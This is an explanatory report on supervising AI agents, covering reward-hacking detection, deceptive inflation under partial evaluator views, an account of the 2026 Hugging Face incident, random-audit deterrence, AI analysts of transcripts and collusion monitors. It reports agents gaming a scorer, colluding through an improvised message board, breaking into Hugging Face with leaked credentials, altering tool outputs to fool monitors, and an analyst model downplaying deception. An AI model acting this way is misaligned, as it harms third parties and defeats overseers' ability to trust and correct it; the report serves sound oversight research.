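Three software engineers reviewed the TRACE transcripts one at a time and largely agreed on which contained hacks, so the TRACE result does not show that single transcripts lacked evidence. The other transcripts in a group probably helped the judges see what normal work looks like. Deshpande and colleagues found that judges reasoned better when they compared an agent's behaviour with a legitimate alternative. Judges also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the transcript had accepted it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the transcripts,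 so hacks that arise naturally may look different.

Some hacks become visible only as training goes on. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with an AI judge that they had given a hidden preference, such as favouring answers that praise themselves. A single such answer may read well, but the hack shows up as a drift over hundreds of training steps. The model learned to exploit the preference in six runs, and an AI agent that compared early and late answers found the hack in all six. The best version of the agent misjudged when the hack began by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six hacks. The agent could also run calculations on the logs, so comparison may not be the only reason it succeeded. Every run in this test contained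 a hack, so the test could not measure a false-positive rate.

### Training with a partial view

When a supervisor with a partial view supplies the reward, the agent can learn to exploit what the supervisor doesn't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare an agent's runs and the agent learns to produce the kind they prefer. In the paper, the human evaluator sees only part of each run and guesses the rest. The argument also applies to an AI judge that scores runs this way.

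In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −4, and a concealed failure is worth −6. Suppose also that half of all attempts fail. An empty log may mean that the agent never tried, which is worth 0, or that it concealed a failure. An evaluator who thinks there is a 10% chance that an empty log conceals a failure values that log at −0.6.

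| Agent | Average value as the evaluator sees it | True average value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves error messages in the log | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Discards error messages | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7 | 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 6 = 0 |

Training favours the second agent unless the evaluator thinks that an empty log is more than two-thirds likely to mean a concealed failure.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation: the agent looks better than before because the evaluator overestimates it more. They also describe overjustification, in which an agent sacrifices real value so that the evaluator won't underestimate it. Their example is a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they have done and leaves no time to plan the next step. If evaluators always see the same thing when the same events occur, an agent that looks best without being best must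 do at least one of the two, compared with an agent that is best without looking best. The argument is brief:

1. An agent's apparent value equals its true value, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate.
2. The agent that looks best has a higher apparent value than the agent that is best, and a lower true value.
3. The overestimate minus the underestimate must therefore be larger for the agent that looks best. Either its overestimate is larger, which is deceptive inflation, or its underestimate is smaller, which is overjustification.

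An evaluator who knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly would not be misled on average. In the example, they would value each empty log at −6, knowing that it concealed a failure. Reading many logs could bring an evaluator closer to this knowledge, because half of the second agent's logs would be empty and none would contain an error.

A training method could also account for the evaluator's limited view. Lang and colleagues show that this sometimes, but not always, recovers what the evaluator wants. For example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors, so feedback on logs cannot teach the agent to prefer either setting. In four small tests where the standard method failed, modelling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They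 suggest combining many low-effort judgements based on partial views with some high-effort ones based on the full run, or letting the evaluator question the agent about what the log leaves out.

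## The Hugging Face incident: many agents gaming one scorer

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company whose platform lets developers share AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. Most were stuck on a task and were trying to find out how OpenAI would score it.

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day and followed six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They used AI analysts to examine most of the material, and the analysts sometimes made mistakes, so many of the counts are estimates.

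### Tasks that no model had solved

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures how well an AI system can attack software. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, and an agent that exploits it can retrieve a flag, a piece of data that serves as proof of success. OpenAI's grader gave credit for a correct flag without checking how the agent had obtained it. An agent could therefore earn this proxy reward without exploiting the weakness, much as a program can pass unit tests with hard-coded answers.

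Agents were supposed to use only the named weakness, but in some tasks that weakness can't lead to the flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

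OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full abilities, so it ran the tests with reduced safeguards. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part in the attack, because they usually kept trying and turned to riskier methods as they went on.

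### A shared channel

OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But all of them installed software from the same internal repository, and on 8 July an agent discovered that it could leave messages there. It had concluded that its task was impossible and asked for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

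Agents have improvised channels like this elsewhere. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) quotes researchers on a case in which OpenAI's agents were supposed to read the web but not write to it. The agents found a way to post on an obscure German wiki, where they asked for answers and pooled results. OpenAI believes that such behaviour grew out of training in which agents worked together through an official tool.

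No agent could learn how the scorer operates on its own, because an agent shuts down when it submits its work. Through the message board, agents could arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after they had submitted, though this risked failing their own task. Some had to be persuaded to take that risk. One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances, then tried to put it off. Another replied that its score was already lost and that the result could save hundreds of others.

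One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents colluded on a large scale, but they sometimes overwrote one another's work or ignored requests to wait.

### Defeating a check that did not exist

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out from public information how to calculate the flag for any task, and submitting it would have earned full marks. But they had read the benchmark's paper, so they expected a model to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the named weakness, a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

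Agents that had already seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they thought the scorer would detect the flag's first appearance in the transcript. The group looked for ways to make a flag look legitimate. Some tried to replace the target programs with easier ones, some worked on altering records, and others worked on interfering with the grading. Knowing how the scorer worked would help with all three.

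Agents thought they might find that information on Hugging Face, in private records of earlier runs. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and on 11 July the group broke in. An AI analyst sorted the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of them gave several.

| Reason for joining | Agents, of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| The scorer's code, information about it or access to it | 97 |
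| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Seeing what might turn up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% were mainly aimed at understanding the scorer. The investigators did not check these classifications in detail, and the two most common reasons are hard to separate, since an agent might seek another run's record to learn about the scoring.

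Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. Many recognised that this was outside their task. One acknowledged this, reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it", and continued. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried.

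The attack did not improve the agents' scores, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The prospect of a supervisor had discouraged the simplest hack, submitting the calculated flag, but the agents then did far more harm trying to get past that supervisor. This doesn't mean that announcing a check generally backfires, because these agents had tasks they couldn't complete honestly and nothing to gain by saying so.

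### What each layer of oversight saw

The grader saw only the flags. Other parts of OpenAI's oversight noticed signs of trouble well before the attack:

| Date | What came to light | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders who handled the July outage were unaware of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the research network | Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run and its message board, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
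| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the repository | OpenAI rebuilt the repository, which erased the board, and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face was dealing with an intrusion by an unknown attacker | It cut off the agents' access and disclosed the attack on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of credentials inside OpenAI | OpenAI began stopping the tests and connected them to the attack the next day |

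Staff at OpenAI had therefore twice seen agents using a message board before the attack. Responders had linked the June activity to the board eight days before the July investigation, but the leaders of that investigation did not know the board existed or why it mattered. An alert about the agents' later activity in OpenAI's own systems finally exposed them, about eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face.

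Signs of this behaviour also appeared in training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Another agent had to set the time on a social media post, which its interface did not allow, so it gave itself administrator powers and changed the time. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had become more common as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

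OpenAI was using chain-of-thought monitors on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. It says its present system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI's timeline puts the agents' first message on the new board at 16:01 UTC on 8 July and the first leak of internal data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. If that leak counts as the breach, the alert would have come within about a day and a half of the first message.

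This is plausible, given how openly the agents reasoned about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors with the incident in mind before making this retrospective assessment, and it gives neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and in June on-call staff let the run continue.

The incident is weak evidence on whether a supervisor needs to be more capable than the agent. OpenAI does not say how capable its monitors are relative to the research model, and no AI supervisor was reading these runs at the time. A weaker model might well have caught the gaming, as GPT-4o caught the two common hacks in OpenAI's 2025 experiment.

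### One transcript or many

A supervisor could have recognised much of the misconduct from a single transcript. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server", so it knew the limits of its task. Others used strangers' credentials or discussed how to fool the scorer. In terms of the bound on monitors, runs like these differed greatly from honest ones.

The size and structure of the group were much harder to see. An agent might receive an assignment from a name it didn't recognise, and its transcript would not show that the same coordinator was directing dozens of others. The messages were terse and hard to follow without context. OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the attack-related activity. From these, the investigators could not tell how sophisticated the coordination was, and they mistook the main coordinator's name for that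 of a project phase. They learned what the name meant only when they had a nearly complete set of about 1,300 transcripts. They could then trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that had produced them.

Other signs appear only in comparisons. Someone who knows which tasks other models have solved can see that the messages were concentrated on unsolved tasks. Probing rose during training, but this trend is visible only across many runs, and each case might have looked like an isolated shortcut.

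A large group is also easier to discover than a lone cheat, even for a monitor that reads transcripts separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30,000 agents are running and that a monitor with a very strict threshold flags 10% of those using the board and 0.1% of the rest:

| Agents on the board | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
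| 50 | 5 | 30 | 14% |
| 1,200 | 120 | 29 | 81% |

A monitor with a 10% detection rate would miss most cheats, but here it would still reveal the group. Staff would need to confirm only one or two alarms before following the messages to other agents. The calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent. Almost all of these agents were copies of one model with the same habits, so a monitor that misread one could have misread most of them.

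### Conflicting accounts of the records

A monitor that reads transcripts depends on the transcripts being accurate. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with theirs. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained tool outputs that an agent had altered. In one of them, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST".

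All the altered outputs the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They know their search missed some cases, and a more skilful alteration would be harder to spot. They still think extensive hidden tampering is unlikely, because they would have expected to find some intermediate attempts too. Agents also had to prepare an alteration in steps visible in their transcripts.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the same interest in tampering but says that no attempt it observed affected "the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, and assumed that a model checking for cheating would have read the same transcripts. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not examine its claims.

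The two statements could both be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors use different records from the ones it gave the investigators. Or OpenAI may have been referring to attempts to change a log after it was written. Agents often tried this, and Wijk and colleagues found no successful attempts by 13 July. In that case, an unaltered log could still mislead a monitor by accurately recording a false output. Neither account shows which explanation is right.

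Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that manipulated their own reasoning to fool the scorer and found none, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read every plan. One agent wondered whether its thoughts were logged. The investigators suggest that training may explain why they found no manipulation, since OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise what models write in their reasoning. That would fit the 2025 experiment, in which such penalties led to concealment. The agents were also trying to deceive an automated scorer, and seldom wrote about hiding anything from people. An agent worried about human readers might have been more careful.

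### When random audits deter an agent

If the agents had expected a stricter check, they might have behaved better or just concealed more. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this choice with a model from the economics of law enforcement. An agent decides whether to break the rules and how much effort to put into hiding it. The developer decides how often to audit and how large a penalty to impose.

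In simplified form, suppose that breaking the rules gains the agent g, concealment costs it k, and an audit then detects the violation with probability d. If the developer audits a share a of runs and the sanction is S, the agent behaves only if

a × d × S ≥ g − k

for every available way of concealing the violation, including not concealing it at all.

In another invented example, cheating is worth 1 more to the agent than behaving, and the sanction is 10. An audit catches 90% of open cheating. The agent can give up 0.2 to conceal its cheating, and an audit then catches only 20%.

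| Runs audited | Value of cheating openly | Value of cheating and concealing it | What the agent does | Chance of catching it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.82 | 0.76 | Cheats openly | 1.8% |
| 5% | 0.55 | 0.70 | Cheats and conceals | 1.0% |
| 41% | −2.69 | −0.02 | Behaves | No cheating to catch |

Raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% makes concealment worthwhile for the agent, so the developer catches it less often despite auditing more. A fall in detected violations is therefore not evidence that the agent is behaving better, as was also true in OpenAI's 2025 training experiment.

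A larger sanction can make up for rare audits. At a sanction of 100, auditing just over 4% of runs is enough in this example. With people, the offender's wealth limits how large a fine can be, whereas a developer writes an AI agent's training objective and can set the penalty much higher. Gans and Holden show that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- The evidence survives concealment. If spending 0.2 lets the agent erase all the evidence, concealed cheating is always worth 0.8, whatever the sanction or the audit rate.
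- The agent can't find out before it acts whether an audit is coming. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable here, because an agent that can identify the unaudited runs can cheat safely in nearly all of them.
- The sanction can exceed the loss of the reward for the task. If the agent can lose only the 1 it gained, concealed cheating is still worth 0.6 when the developer audits every run.

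Gans and Holden conclude that the second and third conditions failed in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had fixed its grader in advance, which made the grader worth investigating. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification, and on an impossible task that would only take away credit they couldn't have earned honestly. Agents that thought they were already disqualified had nothing left to lose. One of them considered ending its run early to help the others and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero."

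In their view, the first condition mostly held because the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts investigators saw to alter it. It is less certain to hold in future, because 7% of transcripts contained altered outputs. If an agent could alter outputs on a large scale without leaving its preparations visible, the evidence needed for any sanction would be unavailable.

One remedy is to reward the agent for stopping. In the example where the agent can lose only its reward and the developer audits every run, the reward for stopping would have to exceed 0.6. But with a reward that high, the agent may also abandon a hard task that it has a 50% chance of solving. The grader would need to distinguish broken tasks from hard ones. Before the test, OpenAI had not managed to do this for the 198 unsolved tasks.

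The model fits some of the agents' behaviour poorly because it describes an agent that weighs its own gains and losses, while many agents on the board damaged their own prospects to help others. Sanctions also work differently on an AI system than on a person. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a penalty written into an objective need not change how an agent ranks its actions, and that an agent may lose nothing through concealment that uses the developer's resources.

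### OpenAI's monitoring since the incident

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its Astra models, the requirement covers all tool use. The monitors examine the agents' reasoning, actions and sequences of activity for signs of reward hacking, deception, sabotage and attempts to bypass security.

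OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor finds something concerning, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June the default was to continue, and the run went on because nobody had judged it necessary to stop. Under the new policy, a false alarm interrupts research if staff can't rule it out in time. OpenAI is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page.

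Besides monitoring, OpenAI tested the safeguards from its coding product, Codex, which had been absent in July. In preliminary experiments, Codex's instructions and software cut the rate at which a model attacked infrastructure outside its task to less than 1% of the original. A second model that reviews risky actions before the agent takes them would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each run that OpenAI tested. These safeguards act before any damage is done, whereas a chain-of-thought monitor that pages a person leaves the agent running until someone responds. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources, and is using more graders that reward models for identifying a broken task or stopping safely.

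In October 2026, METR reported gaps in the monitoring system that OpenAI used for its internal agents in July, including several ways an agent could avoid it.

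## AI analysts investigate the incident

Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident comes from an investigation in which AI did most of the reading. Wijk and two colleagues had 1.2 million message-board entries and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). They directed AI analysts, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol that often managed sub-agents that had sub-agents of their own. The work used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript.

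The analysts were probably about as capable as the agents they studied. OpenAI describes the research model behind most of the attack as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other attackers were copies of Sol. The analysts could read the raw chain of thought of nearly every agent on the board. Nobody had trained the agents against the analysts, and the agents treated an automated scorer as the risk rather than a later investigation.

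### How the investigation worked

The workflow had six main parts:

1. **Rebuilding the board.** Most entries were fragments of files that agents had cut into hundreds or thousands of pieces. Text-matching rules, which analysts helped to write, identified about 5,900 files and 63,000 separate messages.
2. **Dating the actions.** The transcripts gave approximate times only for the start and end of each run. An analyst wrote a script that found moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by running a clock command, and the investigators estimated the times in between.
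3. **Sweeping the transcripts.** In each of twelve sweeps, GPT-5.6 Sol searched every transcript, section by section, for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5.
4. **Following up.** An analyst read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, went back to some of the transcripts and wrote up its conclusions. It sometimes had a sub-agent read a whole transcript and answer questions about it.
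5. **Linking writers to readers.** GPT-5.6 Sol picked out the most important messages that each agent had written or read, so that the investigators could match the two. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then sorted the messages by project.
6. **Checking by hand.** The investigators read many messages and selected parts of many transcripts, and questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

Some of this work was easy to check, including the method for dating events. The investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though one was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test is weaker evidence of accuracy in parts of a transcript that have few of them.

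Over the three visits, OpenAI raised the investigators' limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. If the transcripts averaged three million tokens each (an invented figure), the AI analysts could read all of them in about ten minutes at the higher limit. The investigators' own reading time was harder to expand, and the AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. The investigators had no time to use much of the final analysis from three of the twelve sweeps, including the one on how agents organised themselves into teams.

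### Estimating what was missing

The investigators also needed to know how much of the agents' activity their transcripts covered. They took a random sample of messages from the board and had an analyst search the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. If the transcripts were complete, the analyst should have found every author.

On their second visit, they had only about 285 transcripts. Fifteen of the 100 sampled messages concerned the attack, and the analyst found who wrote three of them. OpenAI later searched in more detail and found who wrote six, so the analyst had missed at least half of those it could have found. Even six of 15 was low enough to show that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts, and OpenAI then supplied a much larger set.

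On the third visit, the investigators told an analyst to search exhaustively for the source of each of 100 new messages and to try other methods if it failed at first. It traced 93 to the exact actions that produced them and six more only to an agent, and could not identify the source of the remaining one. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. With one failure in 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 95% to almost 100%.

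The transcripts contain a smaller share of the activity itself, a little over 90%, because some end early and others have gaps. OpenAI's system sometimes reset an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, which wiped the latest part of its transcript. The sample also came only from the main board, so it excluded any agents that communicated only elsewhere. A separate sweep found several other channels, which probably carried a small share of the messages.

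Tracing a message to the command that wrote it is one of the more trustworthy uses of the analysts, because a person can usually look up the command and compare the text. A claim about why an agent acted is much harder to check.

### What the analysts got wrong

| Task | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| Drafting a figure | An analyst left out a large amount of data, and nobody noticed for some time |
| Comparing two sets of transcripts | An analyst invented several differences |
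| Searching for deception | The first sweep did not pick up the altered tool outputs |
| Searching for tampering | A dedicated sweep missed some of the transcripts with altered outputs |
| Finding agents that considered alerting a person | Only three to six of the ten results were real |
| Sorting messages by project | The classifier confused tampering with transcripts and tampering with the scorer |
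| Looking for anything interesting | Many claims did not hold up, though some of the examples were useful |

The missed alterations matter most, because such an investigation relies on accurate records. The investigators added the dedicated sweep only on their third visit, after follow-up work had uncovered altered outputs. The sweep still missed the alterations made by the agent that had founded the board. Wijk and colleagues think this was mainly because the alterations were complex and took place in background processes, which the analysts found hard to follow. Gaps in the transcripts may also have hidden some.

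The results also depended on how an analyst interpreted its instructions. The sweep that found at least 20% of agents interested in tampering with their transcripts seems to have used a narrow definition. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that included some other ways of tampering with the scorer.

Nobody knows the detection rate of these sweeps, because the investigators had no labelled transcripts like those in MALT. They read some random passages, but an analyst had selected most of the passages they checked, so they were more likely to notice false alarms than misses. Planting some known cases among the transcripts would have let them estimate the detection rate at least roughly.

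METR's frontier risk report of May 2026, which Wijk and colleagues refer to, had already found that agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. Better prompts helped somewhat during the investigation, and the investigators think they could partly fix many of these problems.

### Adopting the agent's viewpoint

GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository as a draft pull request (a proposed change to a project). The agent titled the request "Draft: CI diagnostics" and described it as temporary. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, so the submission looked far more innocent than it was.

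The investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode. It replied that the first analyst might have overstated the problem. It reasoned that the other agents on the board had approved the submission, and that the agent might have believed the repository's owner had approved it too. This account was less accurate than the first. Wijk and colleagues did not see either analyst plainly lie, and have no specific evidence that either played down the deception on purpose.

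One possible cause is that a transcript consists largely of the agent's own explanations, which also swayed the monitors in Shiromani and Richter's tests. In this incident, the explanations may have swayed the analysts even though the agents were not trying to persuade them.

A tendency to excuse agents would not average out over many transcripts, as random errors partly do. It would hardly affect a count of messages, but it could distort conclusions about intent. For example, the investigators found that agents seldom tried to avoid detection by people, but the analysts had selected and summarised most of the evidence for this. In one transcript, an agent considered a method that would be "less suspicious". An analyst argued that the agent was thinking of an automated filter, not a person. The analyst may well be right, but a reader who sees only its summary can't tell a fair reading from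 an excuse. Wijk and colleagues also worry that the analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

The two investigations emphasised different motives, even with the agents' reasoning available. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks and attacked Hugging Face to find or steal them. Wijk and colleagues concluded, partly from an analyst's classification of 100 agents, that the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help. A supervisor that has to infer what an agent is optimising would face the same ambiguity.

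### Using a participant as an investigator

Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had knowingly joined in the unwanted activity, and analysts running on the same model examined the evidence. The final search returned 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from Sol, so some analysts were reading transcripts from their own model.

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the analysts lied or deliberately misled them. Reading so many transcripts about collusion might have made the analysts more likely to collude. The researchers did not notice a specific lie but were not confident that they would have detected one. Ordinary mistakes make deception harder to detect, because an analyst that overlooks an altered record by accident produces the same report as one that leaves it out on purpose.

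Before GPT-5.6 Sol's release, METR (2026) detected more cheating by it than by any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. This record makes Sol a less reassuring investigator, although cheating to get a better score doesn't show that a model will lie when it analyses someone else's work.

A model from another developer would at least have had no part in the attack. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, for its own investigation, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). GLM-5.2 is a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the analysis of malicious software. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own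 computers, which also kept the attacker's data and stolen credentials in-house. It had practical reasons for this choice, and did not yet know which models had attacked it.

Wijk and colleagues also found that safeguards against cyberattacks interfered with their AI analysts. OpenAI gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards, and they call this access crucial to their work. Removing the safeguards prevents the refusals they cause, but it also makes the supervisor less restricted.

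The investigators depended on OpenAI in other ways. OpenAI chose the dates in scope and supplied the transcripts, and the investigators could request more data but could not search its systems themselves. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, and it limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, though their private report to OpenAI contained more than 100. The investigators took no payment beyond the credits, and they say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their main conclusions.

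### What people could have done instead

Wijk and colleagues consider a similar investigation without AI completely infeasible in the time available. If transcripts averaged three million tokens (an invented figure), a typical one would contain about 2.25 million words and take 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Reading all 1,300 would take one person nearly 100 years of full-time work.

But they also believe that a reasonable human researcher, given similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the analysts' errors and written much more useful and better-calibrated reports. The analysts' speed and scale made the investigation possible, even though their judgement was worse than a person's. The investigation did not compare a tree of analysts with a single analyst working through the same material, so it is unclear how much dividing the work helped or whether errors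 grew as findings passed between agents.

Wijk and colleagues had to rely heavily on the analysts, so they are less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

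## AI overseers watching groups of agents

The analysts who investigated the Hugging Face incident reconstructed a group's behaviour weeks afterwards, whereas an overseer agent would try to do this while the group is still working. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) base their case for such overseers on how people police markets. For example, regulators of wholesale electricity markets routinely screen bids for signs that rival firms are coordinating, such as prices that bunch together. Suspicious results can lead to a close audit of the records.

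In the AI version, overseers read a group's messages and actions, learn what normal work looks like, and intervene when agents seem to be colluding. A weak signal leads to closer scrutiny, a stronger one to an audit and limits on communication, and a confident finding to sanctions. Auditors can replay an episode with some messages removed to see whether the coordination persists. Idowu and colleagues want some audits to be random and the people who train agents for performance to have no control over the alarm thresholds.

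These overseers would have no stake in the task's reward. A supervisor that shares a team's reward loses some of it by reporting that the team cheated. But an overseer still needs its own reward, which it may hack, as Rosu and Wang's auditor did. Idowu and colleagues mostly offer proposals, so the evidence has to come from other experiments.

### A supervisor that agents can pay

Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested supervisors that did have a stake. They ran 4,320 games, each with five players and 15 rounds. In each round, every player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pool. Each point in the pool added a fixed amount to each player's score. If that amount is 0.5 and everyone contributes all 10 points, each player gets 25 points a round. If one player keeps its 10 points while the others contribute everything, it gets 30 and the others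 get 20.

One player was the leader, who saw the contributions and could fine the others. In some games, players could also offer the leader points, and the leader could accept them and still impose a fine. The leader and the ordinary players ran on the same model, so there was no capability gap. When that model was GPT-5.6 Luna, a player who contributed nothing got a much smaller average fine if it offered a payment:

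| Leader's instructions | Fine without an offer | Fine with an offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximise your own points | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's points | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group first if the two conflict | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Players chose whether to pay, so part of the difference may have other causes. All the leaders were told to maximise their own points, so the experiment can't show how an overseer with no stake would behave. Allowing payments lowered these groups' earnings by 5.5% to 8.4%. Claude Haiku 5.5 players rarely offered payments, but their leaders often imposed fines so heavy that they used up much of the gain from cooperation.

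Disclosure did not reliably help when Baltaji and Varshney showed all the players a history of contributions, offers to the leader, and the leader's decisions. They also added a scripted player that contributed nothing and offered the leader one point a round. With this player in the group, disclosure lowered earnings by 4.5% to 15.2% in five of the six combinations of model and instructions, and made no significant difference in the sixth. The history showed Luna players that paying the leader worked, and they made at least nine times as many offers. Because the players saw the history, the result isn't evidence against a log that only an overseer can read.

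### Three innocent transcripts

The leaders in these games could see who was contributing nothing. In ordinary group work, misconduct may not be visible in any one agent's record. Suppose that three agents maintain a calendar program and are rewarded if the nightly tests pass:

| Agent | What its transcript contains | Why it looks innocent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Changes the settings so that the nightly run skips tests marked "slow" | The run was taking too long |
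| B | Times every test and marks the ten slowest, including one that checks leap years over four centuries | The labels are accurate |
| C | Rewrites the date function, gets leap years wrong, runs the nightly tests and reports that they pass | The mistake is ordinary and the report is true |

The one test that would have caught C's mistake no longer runs, and all three agents get the reward. A supervisor has good reason to pass all three if it reads their transcripts separately, but if it reads them together it can see that the test stopped running just before the faulty code was added.

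Even then, the supervisor can't tell whether the agents planned this. An earlier message from C asking B to mark the leap-year test as slow would show that they did, but the agents may have used a channel that nobody logs. There may also be no such message, because the combination could have arisen in training without any agent intending it. It is also unclear which agents are responsible. Penalising only C leaves the skipped test in place, and penalising A and B may discourage useful maintenance.

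Cooperation between agents can look like collusion. In *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026), coding agents negotiated for time on one shared computer. Across more than 1,500 recorded runs of eight models, agents made lasting agreements that nobody had asked for, and sometimes gave up a better slot to honour one. Most of these agreements were harmless, but members of some coalitions favoured their partners over other agents with equally good claims. A monitor that flags every standing agreement would also flag the harmless ones.

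Checking each agent separately also multiplies false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flags an innocent agent with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a group of n innocent agents is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If an overseer has a 5% false-positive rate per agent and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% for three well-behaved agents and 34% for eight. Keeping that chance to 1% for eight agents requires a false-positive rate of about 0.13% per agent.

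### What a collusion monitor detects

Some researchers have tried to detect collusion with probes that read every agent's activations, and reported nearly perfect results. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) found three pitfalls in testing these probes.

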